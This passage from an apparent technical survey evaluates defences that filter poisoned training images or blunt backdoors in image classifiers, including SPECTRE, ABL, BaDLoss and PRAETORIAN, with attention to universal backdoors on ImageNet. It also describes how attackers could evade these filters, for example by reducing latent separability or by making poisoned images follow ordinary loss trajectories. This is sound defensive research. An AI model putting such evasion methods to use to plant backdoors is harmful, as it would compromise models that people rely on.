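2. Estimate the mean μ and covariance Σ of the clean images with a robust estimator. It repeatedly looks for a quadratic function of the data that varies more than it would for normally distributed data, deletes the points with extreme values, and recalculates.
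3. Whiten the data by replacing each representation h with w = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ). Clean images now have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so any direction with a much larger variance is suspicious.
4. Score each image with the quantum-entropy (QUE) score described below, and delete the highest-scoring images, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones.

Step 3 requires the robust estimate because an ordinary covariance is computed with the poisoned images included, so whitening with it also shrinks the direction in which they stand out. In one test, Hayase and colleagues used a faint wave pattern as the trigger in 250 images. Their filter removed 2 of the 250 without whitening, 105 with ordinary whitening and 248 with robust whitening.

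The QUE score determines how much each direction counts. If M is the covariance of the whitened data, I the identity matrix and ‖M‖ the largest variance in any direction, the score is

wᵀQw / trace(Q), with Q = exp(α(M − I) / (‖M‖ − 1))

With α = 0, all directions count equally, and the score is the image's mean squared coordinate. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction with the largest variance, until it matches the Spectral Signatures score on whitened data. Hayase and colleagues chose α = 4. With 500 poisoned images and one trigger, this setting missed none, while scoring by the top direction alone missed 118. With 62 poisoned images and three triggers, α = 4 missed five, while equal weighting missed 22.

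The table shows how many poisoned images each filter removed in the CIFAR-10 tests with coloured pixels as triggers. In tests with two or three triggers, each poisoned training image had one of the triggers and the test images had all of them.

| Triggers | Poisoned images | ASR, no defence | Removed by Spectral Signatures | Removed by Activation Clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
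| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 1 | 250 | 89.4% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 1 | 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 186 | 495 |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 204 | 486 |

Activation Clustering did badly even though Hayase and colleagues specified which of its two groups contained the larger share of poison. Spectral Signatures could even make the attack more successful. With 125 poisoned images, it deleted only clean ones, and the attack success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after retraining.

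According to the abstract, SPECTRE completely removes the backdoor, but an appendix lists exceptions for other pairs of classes. When the attacker labelled 125 images of dogs as cats and used three triggers, SPECTRE removed one of the 125, and ASR was 66.8% after retraining, compared with 53.3% without a defence. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network merges clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer in such cases. If so, a defender could try representations from several layers.

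### What breaks when there are many targets

SPECTRE calculates the mean QUE score of every class and filters only the class with the highest mean, which it treats as the target. This worked in all of Hayase and colleagues' tests in which the attack had an ASR above 33%. But Schneider and colleagues pointed out that filtering one class removes at most 0.1% of the poison in a universal backdoor attack.

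A developer can easily remove that limit by skipping the choice of target and filtering every class. The modified filter might work well against an attack with hundreds of poisoned images in each of ten classes. It would still do poorly against a universal backdoor, because two poisoned images in a class are too few for any of these methods to find. Hayase and colleagues ran eight attacks with 15 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, and SPECTRE removed none of the poison. This mattered little for those attacks, since ASR without a defence was below 2% in all eight. With a single-target backdoor, the filter and the attack stop working at roughly the same number of poisoned images. A universal backdoor can work with fewer images per class, because the network learns the trigger's elements from other classes.

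For a class of 1,300 images with two poisoned, the factor ε(1 − ε) in the variance formula is 0.0015. The two images would have to lie 25 standard deviations from the clean mean to double the variance in their direction, and 62 to satisfy Tran and colleagues' condition. Actual distances seem to be much smaller. Tran and colleagues list how far the poison moved the class mean in two CIFAR-10 attacks. That shift equals ε times the poison's distance from the clean mean, so their results imply a distance of two to six standard deviations, depending on how one interprets their variance figures.

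The 15% cutoff in Spectral Signatures is based on the assumption that up to 10% of the class is poisoned, and it would delete 195 of these 1,300 images. A defender who correctly assumed that two images were poisoned would delete only three, but would remove both poisoned images only if they were among the three with the highest scores. If the scores were unrelated to which images were poisoned, the 15% cutoff would remove about 15% of the poisoned images by chance, leaving about 1,700 of 2,000 in the dataset.

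Activation Clustering has the same difficulty. For normally distributed representations, splitting the class in half reduces the total squared distance more than separating two outliers does, unless the outliers are about 20 standard deviations away. The algorithm would therefore return two groups of roughly equal size, and the poisoned images could be in either or both.

Several attacks on one class cause a different problem, even when there are many poisoned images. Two triggers can produce two clusters of poisoned images alongside the clean ones, so an algorithm that looks for two groups has to merge some of the three. Hayase and colleagues' plots show the poisoned images splitting into several clusters when they used two triggers. The number of poisoned images that Activation Clustering removed fell from 375 of 500 to 186. Spectral Signatures also did worse, because no single direction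 captured all the clusters. An attacker can arrange this deliberately, as in the M-to-N attacks with several triggers per class, or two attackers can happen to choose the same target. Allowing more clusters might help with large groups of poisoned images, but not with a group of two images.

### Pooling all the classes

A defender could look for traces of the 30 elements that a universal backdoor's triggers share by first subtracting from each representation the mean of its labelled class. This removes most of the difference between classes such as dogs and lorries. The defender could then pool the remainders, called residuals, from all classes and run SPECTRE's robust estimation, whitening and scoring once on them all.

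Pooling leaves the poisoned share at about 0.16% but raises the number of poisoned images from 2 to 2,000. Tran and colleagues' condition depends only on the share, so the required distance is still 62 standard deviations. Pooling helps by making the covariance more accurate. Even in clean whitened data, some directions have a variance above 1 by chance. For *n* normally distributed points in *d* dimensions, the largest such variance is about (1 + √(*d*/*n*))², a standard result. Poison stands out only if it adds more variance than this chance excess. The table applies the formula to ResNet-18, whose representations have 512 dimensions.

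| | One class | All classes pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,300 | 1.28 million |
| Poisoned images | 2 | 2,000 |
| Images per dimension | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| Largest variance by chance | 2.65 | 1.04 |
| Distance at which poison exceeds it | 33 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |

A distance of five standard deviations is far more plausible than 33. If the residuals were normally distributed, fewer than one clean image in the whole dataset would lie more than five standard deviations out in a given direction, so the filter could also identify the individual poisoned images. Real representations contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Tran and colleagues' condition allows for almost any distribution, which is partly why it requires a much larger distance. The distance actually needed is probably between 5 and 62 standard deviations.

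The method would meet several of the requirements for a defence. It needs no trusted images and works on all classes at once. For 2,000 poisoned images, it would delete 3,000, or 0.23% of the dataset. A defender who did not know how many images were poisoned could assume 1% and delete about 19,000, a tenth of what the 15% cutoff would delete. The method also needs little computation compared with training. In the implementation Hayase and colleagues describe, the main operation takes time proportional to *nd*², about 3 × 10¹¹ steps for the pool.

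This may not work, because the distance of five standard deviations is measured along a single direction that the poisoned images may not share. Each trigger element is either black or white, depending on the class, so its effects could point in opposite directions for different classes and cancel out in the mean. The poison would then appear only as extra variance, perhaps spread over 30 directions, and detecting it would require a typical deviation of about five standard deviations in at least one of them. The QUE score is better suited to this case than Spectral Signatures because it combines several directions.

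The network may also represent a poisoned image much like a clean image with the wrong label. A lorry with the trigger for "beagle" might lie between the lorries and the beagles, and its residual would point towards the lorries. The residuals of other poisoned images would point towards other classes, so no direction would stand out. Ordinary mislabelled images would have the same kind of residual. If 1% of ImageNet-1K's labels were wrong, there would be 12,800 of them, over six times the number of poisoned images.

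Classes also differ in how much their images vary. After whitening with one covariance for the whole pool, more varied classes would have more high scores, and the filter might delete many of their clean images. A defender could limit the number of deletions per class, but an attacker who expected this could concentrate the poison in a few classes. The robust estimator also has no theoretical guarantee here, because the proof requires on the order of *d*²/ε² images, or about 10¹¹. Hayase and colleagues also had too few images for the proof, but their filter still worked in most tests.

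Tran and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues both filtered images within each class, so neither group tested pooling classes. Tran and colleagues came closest when they merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to see whether more variation among clean images would hide the poison. Spectral Signatures removed every poisoned car labelled as a pet in all eight runs. But the merged class had only two kinds of animal, and the number of poisoned images was equal to 5% or 10% of a normal class. Schneider and colleagues' four main defences all modify the trained model, so their results provide little evidence about where the poisoned images lie in representation space.

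Before building a filter, a developer can check whether pooling is viable by planting a universal backdoor with known poisoned images. The developer can then subtract the class means, whiten the residuals with the covariance of the known clean images, and measure how far the poisoned images lie from the mean. If the distance is well below five standard deviations in every direction, pooling is unlikely to work even with a perfect robust estimator.

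### Attacks that avoid separation

All these filters assume that poisoned and clean images have different representations, and an attacker can try to reduce the difference. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* describes attacks that do this. The attacker adds the trigger to some extra images but leaves their labels correct, so the trigger alone doesn't determine the label. The attacker also applies triggers differently in training and in use, which makes the poisoned images more varied and the attack stronger. These attacks evaded existing separation-based filters, with a high ASR and little loss of clean accuracy.

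An attacker could probably combine both techniques with a universal backdoor. Each poisoned training image might show only some of the 30 elements, while images submitted to the finished model would show all of them. But the correctly labelled extra images would add to the number the attacker has to alter, and could weaken a backdoor that has only two poisoned images per class. They would also contain the trigger, which would give a pooled filter more examples to find. Experiments would be needed to show whether the attacker or the defender gains more.

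Researchers have continued to use separation despite these attacks. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new way to measure it, instead of clustering or distances between representations. It aims to detect backdoored models when people share trained models. A defender with a poisoned dataset would still need to find the poisoned images or repair the model.

### A defence for graph neural networks

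PRAETORIAN, a defence for graph neural networks (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*), also searches all classes together. These networks classify items, called nodes, using information from the nodes linked to them. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. The attacker attaches a small group of trigger nodes to some victim nodes and gives the victims the target label.

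PRAETORIAN calculates two scores for each node. For the internal-correlation score, a network reconstructs the node's hidden features from its surroundings. Trigger nodes tend to be easy to reconstruct because they follow a repeated pattern. For the external-influence score, the defence hides a node's features and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change. It combines the scores and passes them from trigger nodes to the victims attached to them. It then ranks the training nodes and places a cutoff at the largest gap. If the scores do not form two clearly separate groups, it deletes nothing.

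The classifier behind the external-influence score is trained on the labels, but the cutoff doesn't depend on them. PRAETORIAN then groups the suspects by label and keeps every label with at least five suspects, so it can find several target classes. Finally, it removes the suspects from the training graph and trains a classifier on the rest, while also training that classifier not to give the suspects their target labels.

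Yang and colleagues' defence reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 85.0% to 0.55% in tests of four attacks on four datasets. When two attacks were modified to use several target labels, ASR after the defence was 0.0% for one and 2.2% for the other. The single-target versions of these two attacks had succeeded at least 91.7% of the time without a defence. The defence needed both its internal correlation score and its external influence score. On a large citation network, one attack still had an ASR of 96.0% when the defence used only internal correlation, and another had an ASR of 92.7% when it used only external influence.

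Much of this does not carry over to images. Photographs in a training set have no links, so a defender has no neighbours whose predictions could be checked. A defender also can't delete the trigger as a set of separate nodes, as in a graph, because it is part of the picture. Yang and colleagues note that defences designed for images often fail on graphs because of such differences, and there is no reason to expect graph defences to transfer to images more easily. The classification problems on these graphs are also much simpler, with between three and 40 classes.

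An image filter could still use the same order of steps, scoring all the data together and only then sorting the suspects by label. It would have to remove the minimum of five suspects per label, because a universal backdoor with two poisoned images per class would fall below that minimum in every class. It would probably also need something like PRAETORIAN's final training step. When Yang and colleagues only removed the suspects and retrained normally, the average attack success rate was still 66.1%, although the defence had found over 90% of the victim and trigger nodes.

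## Finding poisoned training images by how they are learned

The filters above compare what a trained network computes for each image. A defender can also track how the network learns each image, because a label that depends on a trigger may take more or less training to learn than one that depends on the picture itself.

A defence can track how the network learns an image through the image's loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. The loss is 0.1 when that probability is 90%, 4.6 when it is 1%, and 6.9 when the network gives all thousand ImageNet classes equal probability. An image's loss trajectory is the list of its losses after each epoch, or full pass through the training data. Trajectories vary widely among clean images. A sharp photograph of a zebra may reach a low loss within a few epochs, while a blurred one of an unusual dog may never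 do so.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, training a small network each time. In every case the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn works less often or needs more poisoned images.

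A simple cutoff on the loss still works badly. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low one. When Li and colleagues took the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of them were poisoned. Their defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), therefore changes the training:

1. Train for 20 epochs with the loss ℓ replaced by sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5. Whenever an image's loss drops below γ, training pushes it back up.
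2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. Train for 20 more epochs at a low learning rate, reducing the loss on the other images while increasing it on the isolated 1%. This step is called unlearning.

A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the image's label a probability of 61%. In the first step, the loss on clean images stays near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images falls below it because the network learns them quickly. With this change, every image in the isolated 1% was poisoned when Li and colleagues tested a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

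Most of that comes from the unlearning. When 10% of the data is poisoned, isolating 1% leaves nine tenths of the poisoned images in the training set. ASR stayed at 100% when Li and colleagues deleted the isolated images and retrained from scratch, but fell to 3.0% when they unlearned those images instead. All the poisoned images had the same trigger and the same label, so 500 of them could represent all 5,000.

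### When the backdoor is hard to learn

ABL needs the backdoor to be easier to learn than the main task. This was no longer true when Wang and colleagues used an all-to-X attack with ten target classes.

A universal backdoor is hard to learn for another reason. The trigger alone determines the class, but the network has to detect 30 elements and distinguish a thousand combinations of them, each of which may appear in only two training images. Schneider and colleagues measured the gradual rise in ASR on triggered test images, so their result doesn't show whether the network learns the poisoned training images faster or slower than clean ones. A network can memorise two images long before it can apply their trigger to new ones.

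A simpler problem is that the isolation step selects too many images. One per cent of ImageNet-1K is about 12,800 images, so if the attacker poisoned 2,000, at least 84% of the isolated images would be clean. The unlearning step would then push the network away from the correct labels of more than 10,000 images. A defender could instead isolate just 0.05%, or 640 images, but these would cover at most 640 of the thousand triggers. Unlearning them might also weaken the other triggers, because all the triggers share the same elements, but this is a guess based on how poison transfers between classes.

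One encouraging result comes from the CIFAR-10 tests at a poison rate of 0.2%, where ABL kept ASR below 4% even though the isolated set was also five times as large as the set of poisoned images. But Wang and colleagues list only ASR for the defended models, so the effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

### Seven attacks in one training set

Alex and colleagues tested eight existing defences against simultaneous attacks. On CIFAR-10 they used seven: a small checkerboard patch, a single pixel, blended random noise, a blended dimple pattern, sinusoidal stripes, a change to the image's frequencies, and Narcissus, an optimised trigger that needs only 25 images. The stripe and Narcissus attacks leave the labels correct. They omitted Narcissus on GTSRB, and both Narcissus and the single pixel on Imagenette, a set of about 9,500 training images from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Poisoned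 images made up 8% to 10% of each dataset.

Each attack got a random target class, and two attacks could have the same one. Seven random draws from ten classes give about five different classes on average, so many classes in the CIFAR-10 test probably had no backdoor.

Together, the attacks reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Some also made each other more effective. At the same poison rate, the single-pixel attack on GTSRB had an ASR of 1.0% on its own and 93.1% when combined with the other five. A defender who tests attacks one at a time could therefore dismiss one that works when combined with others.

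The table gives the mean ASR over all attacks and the clean accuracy (CA), both in per cent. It includes three defences not yet described. Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of an image that produces the same output, and flags the image as suspicious if that part is very small. Causal Backdoor Defense trains a weak classifier to learn the backdoors, then trains a second classifier to be independent of the first. Poisoned Sample Sensitivity measures how much the network's response changes when an image is transformed.

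| Defence | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 CA | GTSRB ASR | GTSRB CA | Imagenette ASR | Imagenette CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 97.1 | 72.8 | 90.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 81.1 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 97.1 | 50.6 | 88.7 |
| Activation Clustering | 83.2 | 91.8 | 88.8 | 97.8 | 52.1 | 90.2 |
| Spectral Signatures | 46.4 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 96.6 | 30.6 | 89.2 |
| Frequency Analysis | 75.3 | 91.0 | 73.9 | 97.4 | 72.8 | 90.9 |
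| ABL (modified) | 63.9 | 90.7 | 86.2 | 97.1 | 32.8 | 88.1 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 67.2 | 91.0 | 81.7 | 97.1 | 24.7 | 88.1 |
| Causal Backdoor Defense | 15.1 | 70.8 | 9.7 | 72.0 | 25.5 | 58.7 |
| Poisoned Sample Sensitivity | 75.4 | 89.9 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 44.9 | 87.4 |
| BaDLoss | 8.0 | 88.4 | 10.3 | 94.8 | 19.2 | 85.6 |

ABL's results on CIFAR-10 fit the weakness in its premise. It stopped Narcissus (ASR of 5.0%) and largely stopped the frequency attack (14.9%), whose poisoned images ended up with a lower loss than clean ones. The other five attacks kept ASRs above 60%, including the single-pixel attack, whose poisoned images had a higher loss than clean ones throughout. Alex and colleagues add that one quickly learned attack can fill ABL's low-loss set and so shield the others.

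However, they did not run ABL as published. They found the unlearning unstable, so they deleted the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained. Even against the patch alone, this version left an ASR of 92.4% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues got 3.0% against a similar patch at the same poison rate of 1%. The networks also differed, but Li and colleagues' own experiments had already shown that deletion can be much worse than unlearning. The ABL row is therefore good evidence against deleting images because they have low loss, but weak evidence about unlearning. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran over 3,000 experiments on 16 defences and also found that effectiveness varied substantially with the test set-up.

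### BaDLoss

In the loss plots of Alex and colleagues, the network learned some attacks faster than clean images and others more slowly. Narcissus images had a higher loss than clean ones until the tenth epoch and a lower one afterwards. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) likewise warns that faster learning appears mainly early in training. BaDLoss, the defence that Alex and colleagues propose, therefore treats any unusual trajectory as suspicious:

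1. Include 250 trusted images in the training set and train a first model for 30% of the normal number of epochs.
2. After each epoch, record the loss of every training image. Ignore an epoch if its average training loss is more than twice the average of the last three accepted epochs, because simultaneous attacks cause sudden spikes.
3. For each image, find the 50 trusted images with the closest trajectories and compute the score below.
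4. Delete the 40% of images with the highest scores.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.

If *s*ᵢ is the trajectory of image *i*, written as a vector, the score is

(1/50) Σ ln(‖*s*ᵢ − *s*_g‖ + 10⁻⁸)

where the sum runs over the 50 nearest trusted images *g* and ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean distance. The pseudocode in the paper averages the distances without the logarithm, which can rank images differently, so anyone reimplementing the method should try both. Storage is no obstacle. On ImageNet-1K, 15 epochs of losses take up 72 megabytes.

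BaDLoss compares each image with 50 neighbours out of 250 trusted images. If fewer than 50 trusted images share a certain kind of trajectory, clean images of that kind are also compared with dissimilar ones and get high scores. This may partly explain why BaDLoss deleted so many clean images from the smallest GTSRB classes.

BaDLoss's mean ASR was 7.98% on CIFAR-10, 10.29% on GTSRB and 19.17% on Imagenette, while the eight other defences averaged 63.44%, 74.83% and 41.74%. Those averages include defences that did nothing, so it is fairer to compare BaDLoss with the best competitor. On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss had a far lower ASR than every defence that kept clean accuracy above 80%. On GTSRB, Causal Backdoor Defense had a slightly lower ASR than BaDLoss but lost 25 points of accuracy. On Imagenette, BaDLoss's lead is small because Cognitive Distillation's ASR was only 5.5 points higher and its clean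 accuracy was 2.5 points higher.

The stripe attack was the most persistent. BaDLoss reduced its ASR only from 45.4% to 33.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.5% to 53.2% on Imagenette, although on GTSRB it almost eliminated the attack. The stripe attack leaves labels correct, which may make its images look more ordinary, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Narcissus also leaves labels correct and its ASR fell from 99.9% to 7.8%.

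The CIFAR-10 figure is also somewhat uncertain, because Alex and colleagues give the mean ASR for the same setting as 7.98% in one table and 11.35% in another. Nearly all of the difference comes from the random-noise attack, whose ASR is 6.2% in the first table and 29.7% in the second. That attack still succeeded 77.5% of the time with a ResNet-34 in place of the usual ResNet-50.

### How many images BaDLoss has to delete

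BaDLoss deletes 40% of the data, while the versions of Spectral Signatures, ABL and Cognitive Distillation in the same comparison delete 15%. Alex and colleagues also ran BaDLoss with other cutoffs:

| Share deleted | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 CA | GTSRB ASR | GTSRB CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.2 | 91.6 | 76.4 | 97.6 |
| 10% | 82.2 | 91.3 | 48.2 | 96.8 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 91.0 | 35.9 | 97.6 |
| 30% | 33.3 | 89.9 | 24.5 | 96.1 |
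| 40% | 11.4 | 88.4 | 10.5 | 94.8 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 85.8 | 5.0 | 91.5 |

On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss did worse when it deleted 20% of the images than Spectral Signatures did when it deleted 15% (46.4%), so much of BaDLoss's advantage may come from deleting more images. On GTSRB, the trajectories do seem more informative, since BaDLoss got well below the 80.8% of Spectral Signatures by deleting only 10%.

The poison made up about 8% of CIFAR-10, so a perfect filter could have removed all of it by deleting 10% of the images. Deleting the 10% that BaDLoss ranked most suspicious had almost no effect on ASR, so its score evidently ranks many clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

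Alex and colleagues chose the 40% cutoff from these CIFAR-10 results, which they could compute only because they knew the triggers, unlike a defender with a real dataset. They applied the same cutoff to GTSRB and Imagenette without further tuning, so the results on those two are a better guide to how it would perform elsewhere.

When there is less poison, more of the images BaDLoss deletes are clean. In tests with one attack at a time on CIFAR-10, it lowered average clean accuracy from 91.89% to 85.05%, compared with 88.43% when all seven attacks were present, and ASR fell to 4.0%. On GTSRB, BaDLoss left an average ASR of 32.70%. Neural Cleanse, which was designed for situations like this one, with a single target among 43 classes, left 9.72% and had better clean accuracy.

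The GTSRB results also show how much one attack can change the trajectories of another. At the same poison rate, the random-noise attack had an ASR of 67.3% after BaDLoss when it was the only attack and 10.3% when there were five others. More attacks can make the defender's job easier, so the simultaneous test is not necessarily harder for every method.

### Whether it would find a universal backdoor

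BaDLoss was tested against five simultaneous attacks on ImageNet-1K, which shows that it can run on a thousand classes. But those attacks had at most five targets between them, and Alex and colleagues did not test a universal backdoor. Their patch and frequency attacks each used 0.1% of the data, or about 1,280 images with one label. The dimple pattern used about 250 images, and BaDLoss cut its attack success rate from 92.5% to 0.05%.

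BaDLoss scores each image separately, so unlike the statistical filters, it doesn't need a group of poisoned images in each class. In principle, it could work with only two per class, provided their trajectories differ enough from those of clean images.

A poisoned image in a universal backdoor starts as a picture with the wrong label, such as a lorry labelled "beagle". Its loss will stay high until the network learns the trigger or memorises the image. If that happens gradually, its loss trajectory may resemble that of a difficult clean image, of which ImageNet-1K has many. The networks that Schneider and colleagues trained misclassified about 31% of ordinary test images. If a similar share of the 250 trusted images were hard to learn, that would be about 78 images, more than the 50 neighbours BaDLoss needs, and the poisoned images could get low scores. But a network may classify the picture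 as a lorry with such high confidence that the loss for "beagle" is far above that of any difficult clean image.

Triggers might be easier to detect if each class has its own, unrelated to the others. BaDLoss would stop recording after 27 of 90 epochs, long before the network learns these triggers. During those 27 epochs, the poisoned images would probably behave like ordinary mislabelled images.

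Suppose an attacker poisons 8,000 images. If BaDLoss removed 95.1% of them, as it did on GTSRB, about 390 would remain, well below the 2,000 known to be enough for the attack to work. If the scores were unrelated to which images are poisoned, deleting 40% of the dataset would leave 4,800, and ASR would still be around 95%. A developer can find out which case is closer to the truth by planting a universal backdoor, recording the losses and checking where the poisoned images rank. This takes less than a third of a training run.

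The test could also include comparing each image with others that have the same label, instead of with the trusted images. With 250 trusted images for 1,000 classes, at least three quarters of the classes have no trusted example, so BaDLoss can only compare an image from one of those classes, such as a difficult breed of dog, with images from other classes. In a universal backdoor with two poisoned images per class, nearly all the images with a given label are clean and could serve as the reference. This would need no trusted images and would be fairer to difficult classes. It would fail against an attack that puts many poisoned images in one class, such as the ImageNet patch attack, where about half the images in the target class were poisoned, so a defender would have to keep the trusted images as a second reference.

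### Attackers who imitate clean images

An attacker who knows about BaDLoss can try to give poisoned images ordinary trajectories. Alex and colleagues suggest optimising the trigger to do this, which would require a full training run for each candidate trigger. They consider this too much compute to be practical and did not try it.

Methods that need less computation probably exist. Alex and colleagues observed that on CIFAR-10 the network learns random noise unusually slowly at low poison rates and unusually quickly at high ones, so at some rate in between it may learn the noise at the same speed as the clean images. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could vary the number of targets for the same purpose. Either method would take a few training runs on a substitute model. With a universal backdoor, the attacker can also vary things such as the number of elements and how visible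 they are. The invisible triggers of Lin and colleagues, which a graph network generates from the relations between classes, would be an obvious case to test.

Li and colleagues left attacks on ABL's loss threshold to future work. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a similar attack on a later defence that also relies on backdoors being learned quickly. The defence adds a shortcut branch to the network, which is meant to absorb the backdoor early while the main branch learns the real task. The adaptive attacker uses a substitute model to find poisoned images that the network will learn slowly. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the attack's ASR from 99.99% to 0% and raised clean accuracy from 88.23% to 94.49%. This is a good result, but the ASR of nearly 100% without the defence suggests that the trigger was still easy to learn. A universal backdoor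 that works 80% of the time might be a more demanding test.

### Later ways of using the loss

Several later methods split the data into clean and poisoned images repeatedly instead of relying on one cutoff. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists two of them. Adaptively Splitting Dataset keeps revising a clean and a poisoned pool during training, and Progressive Isolation gradually removes clean images from the suspect set.

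*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) strengthens the backdoor to find it. The method trains the model on all the data, keeps the half with the lowest loss, and makes the model unlearn the other half, which is mostly clean. Poisoned images then make up a much larger share of the images with the lowest loss, and the next round starts from these.

Universal backdoors are hard to isolate this way because so few of the training images are poisoned to begin with. At a poison rate of 0.16%, it would take eight halvings, each keeping every poisoned image, to reach a set that is 40% poisoned. If each halving instead lost a tenth of the poisoned images, 43% of them would be left at the end. That could be enough for unlearning, which needs only a representative sample, but not for a filter that has to remove nearly all of them. If poisoned images have a higher loss than most clean ones, the first halving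 would put most of them in the wrong half.

A second model can supply information that the loss alone lacks. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) examines each training image with both the suspect model and the image-text model CLIP. In CLIP, a picture of a lorry should match the label "beagle" poorly, however gradually the suspect model learns to associate them, so a poor match would be a warning sign in every class. Genuine labelling errors would trigger the same warning, but deleting those images does little harm. CLIP would be much less useful against attacks that leave labels correct.

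The method has also had some testing against attacks adapted to evade it, at a poison rate of 5%. When the attackers varied the trigger's position and opacity, many poisoned images escaped detection, but most of these had weak triggers, and the method caught most of the images with strong ones. Missing the weak ones may be harmless in a single-target attack, but a universal backdoor needs so few poisoned images that a defender would have to measure how much the network still learns from those the method misses.

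## Training a model so that poison has less effect

A universal backdoor needs so few poisoned images that a filter has to find nearly all of them. A defender can instead leave the poisoned images in the training set and change the training so that the network learns less from them.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that an ordinary, unpoisoned network misclassifies it. The usual protection is adversarial training, which teaches the network to classify altered images correctly. It solves the problem

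min_θ Σᵢ max_{x′ ∈ B(xᵢ)} ℓ(f_θ(x′), yᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights of the network f, ℓ is the loss, yᵢ is the label of training image xᵢ, and B(xᵢ) contains all the altered versions of xᵢ that the defender wants to allow for. The inner part searches for the version with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. B(xᵢ) often contains every image whose pixels all stay within a fixed budget of the original, such as 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

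Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to an image, so it might also teach the network to ignore triggers. Early results were poor, and Weng and co-workers found in 2020 that adversarial training made backdoors stronger. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the outcome depends on which image changes the defender allows during training. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3 checkerboard patch. When training allowed pixel brightness to change by up to 12 levels, clean accuracy fell to about 80% and the attack success rate (ASR) was still 100%. Training on images with slightly displaced pixels instead gave an ASR of 3.0% and clean accuracy of 84.2%.

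The results were reversed when the trigger was a picture blended faintly over the whole image. Displacing pixels left ASR at about 80%, while changing brightness by at most 4 levels cut it from 98.5% to 4.6%. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on both kinds of change. Across seven attacks, this reduced average ASR from 97.2% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 97.9% to 5.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

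Adversarial training is hard to use because it lowers clean accuracy. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100, far beyond the two-point limit that Schneider and colleagues set. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 is a bad sign for a problem with a thousand classes. All the attacks also had a single target class. Gao and colleagues designed one attack to defeat adversarial training, and its ASR was below 3%. This is weak evidence that the defence works, because the same attack never exceeded 48.7% against ordinary training.

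### Training against simulated poison

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted the idea to poisoning. Their defender attacks his own network throughout training, using images from each batch (the small group of images behind each update of the weights):

1. Put each image in a "poison" group with probability *s*, and otherwise in a "target" group. The main tests used *s* = 0.75.
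2. Choose a wrong label for the images in the target group.
3. Alter the poison group so that training on it would push the network towards the wrong label for the target group.
4. Put the groups back together with all their original labels, and update the network.

A real attacker solves a two-level optimisation problem, searching for poisoned images x_p that minimise ℓ(x_t, y_t, θ(x_p)), the loss for assigning the wrong label y_t to a target image x_t, where θ(x_p) are the weights that result from training on x_p. The defender can't retrain a network for every batch, so he approximates this search with a few steps of a known attack. The strongest attack tested was gradient matching, which alters the poison group until training on it would move the weights in the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label.

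Most of the tests used targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular image and needs no trigger. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and each pixel altered by up to 16 levels, the gradient matching attack succeeded in 90% of 20 trials without the defence and in none with it. The defence reduced clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%. The attackers knew about the defence and prepared their poison on a network trained with it. Geiping and colleagues plotted the representations and found that the defended network treated poisoned images as mislabelled members of the target image's true class. If this carried over to a universal backdoor, the network would still represent a lorry labelled "beagle" as a lorry.

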